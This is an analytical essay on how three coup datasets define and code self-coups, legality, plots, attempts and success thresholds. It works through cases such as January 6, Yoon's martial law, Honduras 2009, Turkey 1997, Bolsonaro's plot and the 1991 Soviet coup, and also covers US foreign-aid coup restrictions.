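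The Cline Center added the label on December 15, 2022. By then the House committee investigating the attack had taken sworn testimony from many witnesses. The Center concluded that Trump had been actively involved in trying to displace the authority of Congress. Althaus said that in January 2021 the researchers knew only that Trump had encouraged the attackers, and that no single piece of evidence changed their minds. They reviewed more material than they had for any other coup.

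The Center's statement doesn't list the acts that made this a self-coup, so the finding is hard to check. *United States*, the Center for Systemic Peace's history of the country's political regime, gives a more specific account. Trump pressed state officials to overturn results or appoint "alternate" electors, organized the rally, and told the crowd to march to the Capitol to stop the certification. He also filed more than sixty lawsuits, but a coder should ignore those because going to court is legal.

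No criminal court decided whether Trump's conduct was illegal. Prosecutors dropped the federal case after he won the 2024 election because the Justice Department doesn't prosecute sitting presidents. The Center's criteria don't require a conviction, so its coders had to judge legality themselves.

The release of December 15, 2022 mistakenly dropped the dissident label from January 6, and the Center restored it a week later, so anyone using the data should check which version they have. Both labels now belong to a single row, so a researcher who deletes every self-coup from the file will also delete January 6 as a dissident coup. The same problem affects many other events, because more than a third of the entries had at least two labels in 2022.

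### How other scholars judged January 6

The attack fails Powell and Thyne's test because Trump was the sitting executive and nobody was trying to unseat him. In an essay with Ben Hammou, Powell himself argues that the attack would be hard to call a coup under any of the modern definitions they reviewed, because a coup has to be against an incumbent. They say "self-coup" is perhaps more suitable.

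Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studies military coups, also rejected the label. According to Smith and Borba, he argued that Trump had called his supporters to arms as a private citizen. Whether Trump acted as a private citizen matters under Singh's definition, which requires part of the armed forces, police or paramilitary forces to take part, but it matters less for a self-coup, because a president can try to stay in office illegally without giving anyone an official order.

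Kinney reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks Trump's overall effort to reverse the election wasn't a coup attempt, but the storming of the Capitol was one, led by civilians and incited by Trump and other prominent conservatives. To show that a crowd can carry out an organized coup attempt, he cites Syria in July 1963, when a civilian mob ambushed military vehicles near the radio station and the defense ministry. He also treats the storming as an example of "coup advocacy", in which civilians promote a coup for a political cause. His other example is the retired general Michael Flynn's proposal to declare martial law and rerun the election in some states, which never led to a coup attempt.

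Smith and Borba found that Google searches for "coup" or *golpe de estado* across the Americas rose during impeachments, protests and power grabs as well as military takeovers. They suggest setting aside the argument over the word and asking whether an act removes a leader or keeps one in office, and how openly it breaks the constitution. Under this scheme, the January 6 assault on Congress belongs with President Alberto Fujimori's 1992 self-coup in Peru. The scheme describes January 6 well, but someone compiling a list of coups still has to decide whether to include it.

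The Center for Systemic Peace has been inconsistent in classifying Trump's actions. In January 2021 it called his continuing efforts an "attempted (presidential) coup", in a notice quoted by the blog post *USA Downgraded from Democracy to Anocracy (“Part Democracy and Part Dictatorship”)*. Powell and Ben Hammou report that the Marshalls considered his actions a self-coup, which their codebook doesn't count as a coup. But the Center now says on its website that its coup dataset lists January 6 as an attempted coup (code 2).

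The same notice lists a successful coup on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. The Center lists it because, in its view, he began to rule by decree, without regard to legal limits on his power. It also lowered the country's democracy score by eight points. The event doesn't meet the definition of a coup in the Marshalls' 2019 codebook, which requires a forceful seizure of office by a dissident or opposition faction, because Trump had won an election and took office on schedule. The conduct the Center describes is closer to the codebook's definition of a self-coup, but that definition requires an autocratic regime, and the Center places the United States only at the "cusp of autocracy".

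### South Korea, December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. A military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and soldiers and police went to the Assembly building. Enough lawmakers got inside to hold a vote, and all 190 present voted to demand an end to martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

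The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The court held that no emergency had justified martial law and that he had violated the constitution by sending troops to obstruct the Assembly. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, a verdict he could appeal.

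The South Korean president's declaration of martial law should count as an attempted self-coup under the Cline Center's rules, and it is a much clearer case than January 6. The president initiated it and targeted the national legislature. The threat was credible because soldiers had entered the building while a decree forbade the Assembly to act. The written decree and the troop deployments show that the effort was organized. Whether the means were illegal is less obvious, because the constitution allows a president to declare martial law, but the Constitutional Court ruled against him on both the lack of an emergency and the use of troops against lawmakers.

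Powell and Thyne's rule excludes the event, even though it was illegal and public and involved soldiers, because Yoon was the chief executive and the soldiers were following his orders. If the same soldiers had tried and failed to arrest him, it would count as a coup attempt.

The Marshalls' published list ends in 2021, so it doesn't cover Yoon's attempt. Under their 2019 codebook, the attempt would appear in neither the coup list nor the self-coup column, because he failed to impose an autocratic regime. The column includes one of his predecessors, Park Chung-hee, who declared martial law in October 1972, dissolved the Assembly and introduced an authoritarian constitution. If the Center for Systemic Peace instead treated Yoon's attempt the way it now treats January 6, it would record a failed coup.

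Even researchers who study self-coups might not count Yoon's attempt as one. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* defines a self-coup as a leader's refusal to hand over power when the rules require it. That definition covers Trump's effort to stay in office after January 20, 2021, but not Yoon's attempt, because Yoon's term ran until 2027.

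## Whether the act was illegal or forceful

In South Korea, a court that the president didn't control ruled against him, so a coder could rely on its judgment. Many coups leave no such ruling, because the new rulers control the judges or nobody dares to sue. The coder then has to decide what was wrong with the way the leader lost power, and the test for that differs across the three datasets.

Powell and Thyne require an illegal act, and Marshall and Marshall require a "forceful seizure". The Cline Center requires an irregular removal, and SamuelRiv's copy of its codebook gives "illegal or extra-legal" acts as examples. An extra-legal act is presumably one that no law authorizes, even if no law clearly forbids it. The Center's test is therefore the easiest to meet, which could matter if someone used AI to gain power by means that no law yet regulates.

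An act can be illegal or forceful without being both. If police drag a properly impeached president out of his palace, they use force legally. If a general privately tells a president to resign by morning or face the tanks, he breaks the law, but he has used force only if a threat counts as force.

Powell and Thyne's codebook uses "unconstitutional means" where their article uses "illegal". A minister who bribes legislators to pass a vote of no confidence breaks criminal law but follows the constitution's procedure, so the act could meet the "illegal" test but not the "unconstitutional" one. Powell still uses "illegal" on the project page, so that is the safer word to apply.

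### Why no test requires deaths

Powell and Thyne set no minimum number of deaths, partly to keep coups distinct from civil wars. Datasets of armed conflict often set one. Powell and Thyne mention a threshold of 25 battle deaths in connection with the Uppsala/PRIO conflict dataset, where they found 38 events they would call coups. Applying that threshold to a list of coups would exclude most of them, since most are bloodless. It would also over-represent badly planned coups, because plotters who meet no resistance have little reason to use violence.

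The Systemic Peace list also counts coups without deaths as "forceful". Marshall's older table for Africa records Major Mathieu Kerekou's coup in Benin in October 1972 as a success with no deaths. The same table gives 999 deaths for Benin's 1963 coup, but in the 2019 codebook 999 means that reports gave no figure, so including it in an average would inflate the result.

### What the legality test removes

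Powell and Thyne rejected 45 alleged coups because they were legal. Most resulted from proceedings that resembled impeachment. They rejected Khaled el-Azm's rise to premier of Syria in 1962, for example, because the previous premier had announced his cabinet's resignation before the Assembly gave el-Azm its vote of confidence. Judging by the percentages in the article, about seven of the 45 were on the Marshalls' 2007 list.

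Thailand in 2008 is a harder case. During mass protests, General Anupong publicly and bluntly advised Prime Minister Somchai to step down. Powell and Thyne call this "perfectly legal" and treat it as political pressure, which is common wherever people are free to organize. It would have been much closer to a coup under Finer's older approach, which looked at any military "intervention" in civilian affairs.

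Leaving out the 2008 Thai case is reasonable, because Somchai refused the army chief's advice and the army didn't remove him. But calling the advice "perfectly legal" is too strong. The army had overthrown Thaksin Shinawatra only two years earlier, so advice from its chief carried more weight than advice from a newspaper editor would. Whether it was a threat depends on what the general meant to do if Somchai refused, and a coder can't determine that from a public statement.

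### Resignations under pressure

The Cline Center's forced-resignation type covers only leaders who face illegal or extra-legal removal. President Richard Nixon's resignation in 1974 doesn't count, because he faced impeachment. The rule is sensible, but to apply it the coder has to judge the legality of a removal that never happened.

Marshall and Marshall exclude coerced resignations from their coup list and flag them in a column of the companion file. The column covers executives who resign because of poor performance or lost authority, amid growing public discontent and demonstrations. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* doesn't mention impeachment in its description of this column, but the 2019 codebook adds impeachment proceedings, including those that fail to remove anyone.

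The column therefore combines very different events. It includes Nixon, and Rolandas Paksas of Lithuania, whom parliament impeached in 2004. It also includes Fernando Lugo of Paraguay, who had two hours to prepare his defense before his impeachment in 2012, and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, who resigned in 2017 after the commander of the armed forces took him into custody. The Cline Center codes Mugabe's removal as a realized military coup.

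The Marshalls say that coerced resignations don't substantially change a regime's leadership. That could explain why they put Zimbabwe in this column, since Mugabe's party stayed in power, but not why they put Iran in January 1979 there too. The Shah's departure led to an Islamic theocracy.

They have also classified one event in two ways. Marshall's older Africa table lists a successful coup in Benin on 29 November 1965, with Congacou, the president of the National Assembly, as its leader. The 2019 codebook dates the same handover two days earlier and lists it as a coerced resignation, because the president and prime minister had resigned under pressure from parliament and finally the army.

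### Turkey, 1997

In 1997 Turkey's generals presented the government with what ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, calls "so-called recommendations" at a National Security Council meeting. Prime Minister Necmettin Erbakan, an Islamist, accepted some of them and resigned soon afterwards. People often call this the "postmodern" coup because the army used no force. Esen (2020), a political scientist, counts it as one of four times the Turkish army toppled a civilian government, along with 1960, 1971 and 1980.

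Powell and Thyne leave out the Turkish generals' 1997 action against Erbakan. When Taylor (2016) asked Powell about this for *Map*, a *Washington Post* article, Powell replied that "we can't definitively say the action was actually illegal". He cited the research of Ömer Aslan of Bilkent, who concluded, even after new evidence came to light, that the generals ultimately relied on legal procedures to undermine Erbakan.

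Powell's answer shows that he excludes an event when its legality is uncertain. This keeps doubtful cases out of the data, but it can also leave out officers who seize power by arguably legal means. In the same interview, Powell said that coups had become rarer, partly because international organizations now punish governments that come to power through them. If the threat of punishment has also led some officers to use legal procedures, the data will exaggerate the decline. It is impossible to say by how much without a count of such cases.

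The Cline Center appears to count Erbakan's fall in Turkey as a coup. SamuelRiv's copy of its data lists a realized coup on 30 June 1997, the day Erbakan's successor took office, with the labels "military" and "resign". The row shows no country, but the date and labels fit his resignation. The Center must have concluded that Erbakan faced an imminent threat of illegal removal to code the event this way. That is a fair reading given the army's record, though the generals never had to carry out the threat. The Marshalls don't include Erbakan among their coerced resignations, and his fall does not seem to meet their definition of a coup because no force was used.

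### Honduras, 2009

On 28 June 2009, soldiers arrested President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras and sent him into exile. According to the Marshalls, he had been planning an illegal referendum on the one-term limit for presidents. Congress and the courts endorsed the army's action, and Congress appointed its own head, Roberto Micheletti, to serve out Zelaya's term.

Powell and Thyne and the Cline Center both include the event, and Powell still described it as a successful coup in 2016. The Marshalls list it as a coerced resignation, although they write in their entry that the military ousted the leader and don't mention a resignation. They add that the army acted to stop an illegal vote and that "constitutional procedure was subsequently followed".

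Those legal arguments don't belong in a list whose criterion is force. Soldiers who arrest a president and expel him from his country have plainly used force, whatever Congress does next. The Marshalls could still argue that policy or leadership didn't change enough, but they don't do so in their entry.

The Honduran army's legal case is also weaker than the courts' support suggests. Judges can order a president's arrest, but the constitution forbids expelling citizens, so the exile was illegal even if the arrest was legal. Powell and Thyne don't explain their decision in the article, but the illegal exile would be enough to justify it. It would also explain why they treat Honduras differently from Turkey, where the prime minister signed his own resignation and the generals could cite a procedure for every step.

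### Who decides what was legal

A coder who accepts the latest court ruling will sometimes be accepting the word of the people who seized power. It is better to apply the law as it stood before the event began and ignore any approval from judges under the new rulers. This works well when generals suspend the constitution and govern by decree, because the old constitution clearly didn't allow this.

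Coders can read even the old law too generously, because a general duty to protect the state doesn't authorize every method of doing so. ADST states that Turkey's constitution gives the army authority to intervene to quell turmoil, which is close to the generals' own view. A coder who accepted this would have to call the 1980 takeover legal, although ADST itself describes it as the bloodiest in Turkey's history.

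The rule helps less when an existing court or parliament acts during the crisis. In the Philippines in January 2001, President Joseph Estrada lost the support of the police and the military during huge protests. The Supreme Court then ruled that the presidency was vacant, and the vice president took over. The Marshalls treat this as a coerced resignation. The Cline Center's data list it as a realized coup and label it both a forced resignation and a popular revolt.

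Ukraine in February 2014 raises the same problem. President Viktor Yanukovych left the capital after deadly clashes with protesters, and parliament ruled that he had withdrawn from office. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* reports that Powell's data counted this as a coup attempt, but says it arguably wasn't one. The Marshalls call it a resignation. To apply the legality test, a coder has to decide whether parliament could lawfully treat a president's flight as a withdrawal, and either answer supports one side of the dispute.

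Illegality is also harder to judge when the ruler came to power illegally. The soldiers who fought in Niamey in August 2026 were attacking a junta that had taken power in a coup in 2023. If an act were illegal only when it targeted a lawful ruler, no attack on a junta would count. Powell and Thyne avoid this problem by referring to the "sitting" executive, so it doesn't matter how the incumbent came to power.

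So a coder can't entirely avoid taking sides. A test of force comes closest to neutral, because reporters can see whether soldiers have surrounded a palace, but Honduras and Zimbabwe show that the Marshalls don't apply their test consistently. Coders could at least record the disputed facts separately: whether anyone used or threatened force, whether the leader left by the prescribed procedure, and which court ruled on it and when. Powell and Thyne do a little of this by marking the events they considered legal in their file of rejected candidates, so a researcher who disagrees can include them.

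### When a government has to use the word

An entry in a dataset has no legal effect, but a government's finding that a coup has happened may cost somebody money. Governments therefore consider more than accuracy when they decide what to call an event. After the fighting in Niamey, The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) cited state media, which blamed "hundreds of disaffected soldiers". Powell has provisionally coded the event as a coup attempt, but a regime that wants to look secure has good reason to call it a mutiny.

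In the United States, the word "coup" matters because Section 7008 of the annual law that funds foreign aid restricts aid after some coups. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* describes deciding whether the section applies as integral to any US response to a coup. Congress first considered such restrictions in the 1980s, when it feared a coup in El Salvador, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2023).

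The updated edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), describes the rule as of September 2025. The U.S. government must stop most direct aid to another government if the military has deposed a "duly elected" leader or played "a decisive role" in deposing one. Aid can resume once the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. Humanitarian aid and support for democracy are among the exceptions, so in practice the rule mainly stops military assistance. Since the 2023 budget, the secretary has also been able to waive the rule for particular programs on national security grounds, and first did so in 2024 for maritime security aid to Gabon.

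Congress passed a new funding act on 3 February 2026, according to The ONE Campaign's *Summary of FY26 NSRP Appropriations Congressional Requirements*, so anyone applying the rule should check the current text.

This is a narrower test than any of the three datasets uses. The August 2026 attempt in Niger wouldn't have met it even if successful, because nobody had elected the junta. The law doesn't define "duly elected" or set a deadline for deciding whether a coup has taken place, and officials have used both gaps. The table compares officials' positions on six events with the Cline Center's coding, taken from SamuelRiv's copy. The Center counts all six as realized coups.

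| Event | US position | Cline Center type |
|---|---|---|
| **Honduras 2009** | A "coup d'état" but not a "military coup" | Military, palace |
| **Niger 2010** | The president had already extended his rule improperly, which suggested he was no longer duly elected | Military |
| **Egypt 2013** | No finding either way | Military |
| **Burkina Faso 2014** | A "popular uprising" | Military, popular revolt |
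| **Zimbabwe 2017** | Officials did not call it a coup | Military |
| **Algeria 2019** | No public comment on whether it was a coup | Military, forced resignation, popular revolt |

Some of these positions were reasonable. The Marshalls also do not count the events in Honduras, Burkina Faso and Zimbabwe as coups, and the point about Niger's president was a fair reading of the law. The United States suspended aid to Honduras and Niger anyway, but without a formal finding, which left officials free to restart some programs when they chose. Congress later changed the provision's title from "military coups" to "coups d'état", which removed the distinction officials had relied on in Honduras.

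The State Department's handling of Egypt is much harder to defend. In July 2013, amid protests, the army deposed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. This fits the wording of Section 7008 almost exactly, but the department avoided the problem by never deciding whether it was a coup. Starting with the 2014 budget, Congress let aid to Egypt continue, with conditions, despite other legal restrictions.

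Soldiers in Niger overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023, while the United States had troops and a drone base in the country. The State Department did not formally call it a coup until 10 October, eleven weeks later. A coder using Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule could have recorded a successful coup on 2 August. The soldiers' conduct in July was clear by September, but the delay gave diplomats time to negotiate for Bazoum's return and kept the base out of the dispute for a while. A coder therefore shouldn't treat official silence as evidence that no coup took place.

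The African Union uses a broader term, "unconstitutional change of government". Its Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, adopted in 2007, applies the term to coups against democratically elected governments and to the replacement of such governments by mercenaries, armed dissidents or rebels. Powell and Thyne would exclude most takeovers by these groups unless a state insider took part. The charter also covers incumbents who lose an election and refuse to leave, and constitutional changes that undermine democratic transfers of power. The African Union can therefore impose sanctions over an event that none of the three datasets lists as a coup.

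The Union's usual penalty is suspension from its activities. It suspended Guinea after Mamady Doumbouya overthrew President Alpha Condé in 2021, and News Central's *AU Lifts Guinea Sanctions After Vote* reports that the Union readmitted the country after the election of December 2025. Doumbouya won that election with 86.7% of the vote, although the charter bars people who carry out an unconstitutional change of government from standing in the election that restores democracy. Africanews (2026) reports that opposition candidates complained of widespread irregularities and that the Union congratulated Doumbouya on his victory.

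## Telling a plot, an attempt and a success apart

After deciding that an act was illegal, a coder still has to decide how far it got. In 1970 the political scientist Claude Welch called a coup "a sharp, clear event" that is easy to date, but Powell and Thyne point out that he was speaking only of successful coups. A change of president is easy to notice, but if officers abandon their plan the night before, the only trace may be a police file, and the police may have invented the plot.

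### When planning becomes an attempt

Powell and Thyne require an attempt to be "overt" and "actual", two conditions they took from Finer. An attempt is actual if the allegation of it didn't first appear at a later trial.

Powell and Thyne give two reasons for leaving out plots and rumors. Many plots are too mundane for large news organizations to report, so any list of them would be incomplete. Governments also have reasons to exaggerate plots or make them up. Powell and Thyne quote Harvey Kebschull, who wrote in 1994 that an alleged plot could be "deliberately contrived nonsense" that gave a regime an excuse to declare emergency rule or suppress a particular group.

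In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government said it had foiled a plot and arrested eight senior police officers. Powell and Thyne exclude this event because nobody had tried to take over the government and the officers might never have done so. It is one of 167 events they rejected for lack of an overt attempt.

*African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023), a history of eleven coup attempts, describes an attack on the presidential palace in Niamey, Niger. At about 3 a.m. on 31 March 2021, an air force unit drove toward the palace in three heavily armed vehicles, then fled after half an hour of gunfire. Neither the attackers nor their alleged leader, Captain Sani Saley Gouroza, ever explained publicly what they wanted. A coder can still record a failed attempt, because armed soldiers attacked the palace two days before a new president was due to take office.

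In April 2022 the government arrested Ousmane Cissé, a former interior minister. It accused him of involvement in the 2021 attack and of plotting another coup for March 2022, when President Bazoum was in Turkey. Even if the second accusation is true, Powell and Thyne's rule excludes the plot because no soldiers moved that March.

A coder can apply the rule without knowing what the plotters were thinking, but Powell and Thyne don't say how far a move must go or who must see it. For example, soldiers who leave their barracks and turn back at the first checkpoint have moved, even if no reporter hears of it.

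The rule also makes the count depend on how good the secret police are. If they arrest a group of plotting officers before the tanks are in the street, the list has no entry, but if they make the arrests afterwards, it has a failed attempt. A government that watches its army closely will therefore seem to face fewer challenges than it does, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that its army is loyal.

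Including plots would reduce that problem, but a government with a large secret police force is also well placed to invent plots, and outsiders will find it hard to check its claims.

### Discovered plots and alleged plots

The Cline Center accepts this risk and lists conspiracies, but only those "discovered and disrupted in the planning stages", according to SamuelRiv's copy of its codebook. It counts a coup as attempted if the plotters had started to carry it out but didn't remove the target or end the target's ability to govern. The Center doesn't require the first step to be visible.

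Since the second edition of its dataset, in 2020, the Cline Center has also required at least two sources for every event. This protects against simple mistakes more than against a government's lies, because two newspapers can report the same official statement.

In April 2009, Ethiopia's government announced that it had foiled a coup by members of the opposition group Ginbot 7, which called this a "baseless accusation". In SamuelRiv's copy of the data, the Center lists the event as a conspiracy by soldiers and dissidents, and the row doesn't mention the denial.

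News reports often call a plot an "attempt", so an event's name is a poor guide to its code. SamuelRiv links one row, dated 8 October 2016, to an article about that year's "coup d'état attempt" in Burkina Faso, but the Center codes it as a conspiracy.

The Systemic Peace list separates plots that the authorities discovered (code 3) from those they alleged (code 4). In both cases the information comes from government officials. Marshall and Marshall explain that allegations usually involve "less formal adjudication procedures" and that the authorities often use them to justify repressing opposition leaders.

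A trial therefore has nearly opposite effects on the two lists. Powell and Thyne treat an allegation that first appears in court as a reason to exclude an event, whereas the Marshalls consider a plot more believable if it led to a formal legal process. Both approaches can lead to errors in some countries. Powell and Thyne disregard the findings of an independent court along with those of a show trial, and the Marshalls could find a dictator's allegation more believable because he staged a trial.

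Marshall's older table for Africa gives code 4 to events in Guinea-Bissau in 1985 and 2001. The Cline Center probably lists both as conspiracies. SamuelRiv's copy has conspiracies dated 7 November 1985 and 2 December 2001, but neither row shows a country. After the 1985 allegation, the government executed Vice President Paulo Correia. If he was innocent, the event was a purge, and its victim appears in the data as a plotter. Researchers can at least use the Marshalls' extra code to identify events that may be like this, and drop the whole category.

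The table below applies the three sets of rules to some typical situations.

| What happened | Powell-Thyne list | Cline Center list | Systemic Peace list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soldiers attack the palace and lose** | Failed attempt (1) | Attempted coup | Failed attempt (2) |
| **Police arrest the plotters before they act, and a court examines the evidence** | No entry | Conspiracy | Plot (3) |
| **A government announces a plot and jails its opponents without a proper trial** | No entry | Conspiracy, if there are two sources | Alleged plot (4) |
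| **The plotters give up before anyone discovers them** | No entry | Unclear | Unclear |

The definitions don't cover the case in the last row. It doesn't quite fit the Cline Center's definition of a conspiracy, because nobody discovered the plot in time to disrupt it. It isn't an attempted coup either, because the plotters never started.

### How news coverage affects the record

All three lists rely heavily on news reports. Powell and Thyne cite the *New York Times* as the source for 77% of their events, though they also searched international news agencies such as Agence France-Presse and Xinhua. The Marshalls started from *Keesing's Record of World Events*, a digest of world news, then compared their list with other datasets.

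Powell and Thyne worried that they might have missed attempts in countries with few Western reporters. To test this, they examined the 171 alleged coups that earlier scholars had listed but for which their own search found no evidence. If Western newspapers had neglected some regions or periods, these unverifiable events should have been more common there.

They were somewhat more common in regions that Western media cover least, but chance alone would produce differences that large more than a third of the time (χ² = 4.27, p < 0.37). The correlation with the year of the event was also weak (r = −0.15, p < 0.25). Powell and Thyne concluded that their reliance on Western media had not produced a systematic bias.

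That conclusion is too strong, because the test can only detect events that somebody else had already listed. If soldiers moved briefly against a president and no scholar heard of it, the event isn't among the 171. A result that could be due to chance also doesn't rule out a bias, especially in a comparison of only five regions.

We also learn little about plots from the test, because Powell and Thyne placed most of them in a different category, for events that happened or may have happened but involved no overt attempt. Foreign news is probably a worse source on plots than on attempts, because a plot involves no gunfire in the capital for a correspondent to hear. Correspondents usually learn of a plot when the government announces it, so lists compiled from international news are likely to miss the plots that governments keep quiet and include the ones they want people to know about, some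 of which are false.

Local newspapers might help in a country with a free press. In a dictatorship they may only add more copies of the official account.

### Brazil, December 2022

In October 2022, President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil lost reelection to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. On 11 September 2025, a panel of the Supreme Federal Court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup, among other crimes, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. According to the prosecution, he had discussed with the heads of the armed forces a decree that would have overturned the election. The commanders of the army and the air force refused to take part.

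The Cline Center first coded an event in Brazil in December 2022 as an attempted coup. It probably added the event in February 2023, along with others from 2022. On 27 February 2024, a year and a half before the verdict, it recoded the event as a conspiracy. One part of its version history gives the event's date as December 2023, which must be a mistake, because Bolsonaro had left office by then. The Center doesn't explain why it recoded the event or specify which acts it was coding.

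The verdict and the coding don't necessarily contradict each other. Brazil's criminal code makes it a crime to *try* to depose a legitimate government by violence or serious threat. The law has to punish the attempt, because plotters who succeed are unlikely to face trial. Judges therefore have reason to treat fairly early steps as an attempt, whereas a coder needs to distinguish early steps from tanks in the street. But Luiz Fux, the only one of the five judges to vote for acquittal, argued that the discussions hadn't gone beyond preparation.

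"Conspiracy" is the better label if the event consisted only of meetings about a decree that Bolsonaro never signed. It still fits the Center's definition imperfectly, because the commanders' refusal stopped the plan before the police discovered it.

But prosecutors also described an operation on 15 December 2022, in which soldiers took up positions in Brasília to seize or kill Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, and then called it off. If that account is right, someone had begun to carry out the plan, and "attempted coup" is a defensible code. The police published the details in November 2024, months after the Center had changed its code for the event. The release notes for January 2025 and February 2026 list no further change to that code, and the Center ought to review it.

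Powell and Thyne's rules exclude the Brazilian plot for three reasons, any of which would be enough. Bolsonaro was still the chief executive, nobody made a visible move to seize power, and much of the evidence emerged in the criminal case. The storming of government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023 is a separate event. It was visible, and Lula was president by then, but it would count only if the coder found that state insiders had taken part in an effort to unseat him.

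The Marshalls' 2019 codebook has no obvious category for Bolsonaro's plan, for the same reasons that it has none for Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea.

### Where the seven-day rule comes from

Powell and Thyne's seven-day threshold for success comes from William Thompson, who in 1973 counted a coup as successful if the "post-coup ruling arrangement" lasted at least a week. Later scholars, including Robert Jackman and Patrick McGowan, used the same threshold. Powell and Thyne admit that it is "somewhat arbitrary".

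Thompson's wording differs a little from Powell and Thyne's. When President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso resigned on 31 October 2014, the army chief declared himself head of state, and another officer, Isaac Zida, displaced him the next day. The ruling arrangement, government by the army, lasted more than a week, but the man who first claimed power held it for a day. A coder using Powell and Thyne's rule would reach the same result as one using Thompson's only by treating the two officers as members of one group.

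Powell and Thyne also considered Rosemary O'Kane's 1987 definition of success as the installation of a government "of the conspirators' own choosing". They call her approach theoretically stronger, and it seems closer to what people mean by a successful coup, since a general who hands power to his preferred civilian after two days has got what he wanted.

They rejected it because it assumes that plotters want to choose the next government, when some may only want to remove a leader or change the political system. A coder would have to know the plotters' real motives, and coup leaders nearly always say they are acting for freedom and democracy.

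Powell and Thyne give the example of Mauritania, where soldiers overthrew President Maaouya Ould Sid'Ahmed Taya on 3 August 2005. The coup leaders later held elections and banned members of the military from running. They argue that the military brought down the regime but did not install a government of its own choosing, so O'Kane's definition would be hard to apply to a coup that obviously succeeded.

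The example is weaker than they suggest. As SamuelRiv notes beside the Cline Center's entry, the soldiers replaced Taya's government with a military council under Ely Ould Mohamed Vall. The council ruled for about 20 months. The conspirators chose this government, even if they didn't choose the elected one that followed, so the coup passes O'Kane's test if the coder looks at the first government.

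Guinea-Bissau in 1999 would have been a better example. According to the Marshalls, General Ansumane Mané drove President João Bernardo Vieira from power in May and quickly gave way to a transitional civilian government. A coder using O'Kane's definition would need to know whether Mané chose those civilians or merely accepted them.

The seven-day rule avoids most, but not all, of this guesswork. On the project's website, Powell now describes a success as an episode in which the perpetrators "(or their agents)" hold power for a week. The addition makes sense because soldiers often govern through a civilian. But a coder must then decide whether a new president is the soldiers' agent by asking who chose him and who could dismiss him, which is close to O'Kane's question. In Honduras in 2009, Congress appointed Roberto Micheletti after the army had expelled President Zelaya. A coder can call that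 a success only by treating Micheletti as the army's agent or by counting members of Congress among the perpetrators.

### A month in power, or none at all

Marshall and Marshall don't explain why they set their threshold at a month. Under their rule, a coup whose government falls after two weeks is a failure, whereas Powell and Thyne would count it as a success. A longer threshold makes sense for studying how coups change a country's policies, because a government can do little in a week. It is less useful for studying whether soldiers can seize power in the first place.

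The Cline Center sets no minimum, and according to SamuelRiv's copy of the codebook, the plotters "need not accomplish the effective takeover of the state apparatus". If soldiers drive out the president and a rival party takes over that evening, the soldiers have still carried out a realized coup.

This definition uses a different criterion from the other two. A researcher who takes "realized" to mean "successful" will count some coups as successes even though the old leader returned to power within days.

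The following table applies the rules to three short-lived coups and, for comparison, to Mauritania. The Cline Center's entries come from SamuelRiv's copy.

| Event | Time in power | Powell-Thyne rule | Systemic Peace rule | Cline Center entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, August 1991** | About 3 days | Failed | Failed | Probably one realized coup, dated 21 August |
| **Venezuela, April 2002** | About 2 days | Failed | Failed | Two realized coups, dated 12 and 13 April |
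| **Burkina Faso, September 2015** | 6 or 7 days, depending on the starting date | Failed, but only just | Failed | One realized coup, dated 16 September |
| **Mauritania, August 2005** | About 20 months | Successful | Successful | One realized coup, dated 3 August |

### The Soviet Union, 1991

On 18 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. They included the vice president, the prime minister, the defense minister and the head of the KGB. The next day they announced that a committee had taken charge, but it collapsed on 21 August and Gorbachev returned to Moscow.

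Powell and Thyne say the plotters deposed Gorbachev for three days, but that it would be difficult to call the attempt a success overall, and few people would disagree. The attempt counts as a failure under a seven-day threshold, as it would under any threshold longer than three days.

Powell and Thyne list the event under Russia, as one of the few cases missing from all 14 earlier datasets. Several of those datasets stopped before 1991, but the Marshalls' 2007 edition covered the whole period and included failed attempts. Television crews were filming the tanks in Moscow, so a lack of news coverage can't explain the omission. The Marshalls compared their list with Powell and Thyne's in mid-2011 and added some events, possibly including this one.

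The Cline Center seems to count the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev as realized. SamuelRiv's copy of the data lists a realized military and palace coup on 21 August 1991, with the leader under house arrest. The row shows no country, but the details fit Gorbachev. He couldn't govern while he was cut off in Crimea, so coding the coup as realized follows from the Cline Center's definition. The date is odd, because the coup failed on 21 August. The row also has the forced-resignation label, although Gorbachev didn't resign as president until December.

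### Venezuela, 2002

In April 2002, after a huge opposition march and deadly shootings in Caracas, senior officers detained President Hugo Chávez. Pedro Carmona, the head of the country's main business federation, declared himself president and dissolved the National Assembly. CEPR's *The enduring legacy of Venezuela's short-lived 2002 coup d'etat* (2022) dates the coup to 11 April and credits a mass mobilization of Venezuelans with overturning it two days later. Soldiers loyal to Chávez also helped bring him back.

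Under Powell and Thyne's rule this is one failed attempt, since the plotters held power for about two days. Chávez's return isn't a second coup, because Carmona had no lawful claim to the office and the aim was to restore the president the officers had removed. But Powell and Thyne normally ignore how a sitting executive came to power, so to exclude Chávez's return they would have to say that Carmona never held power firmly enough to count as a sitting executive.

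The Cline Center takes the opposite view. SamuelRiv's copy lists one realized coup on 12 April, by soldiers, dissidents and a popular revolt, and another on 13 April, also labeled a counter-coup. These rows don't show a country either, but they closely match events in Venezuela. The second fits the codebook's counter-coup type because Chávez's side regained power within a month.

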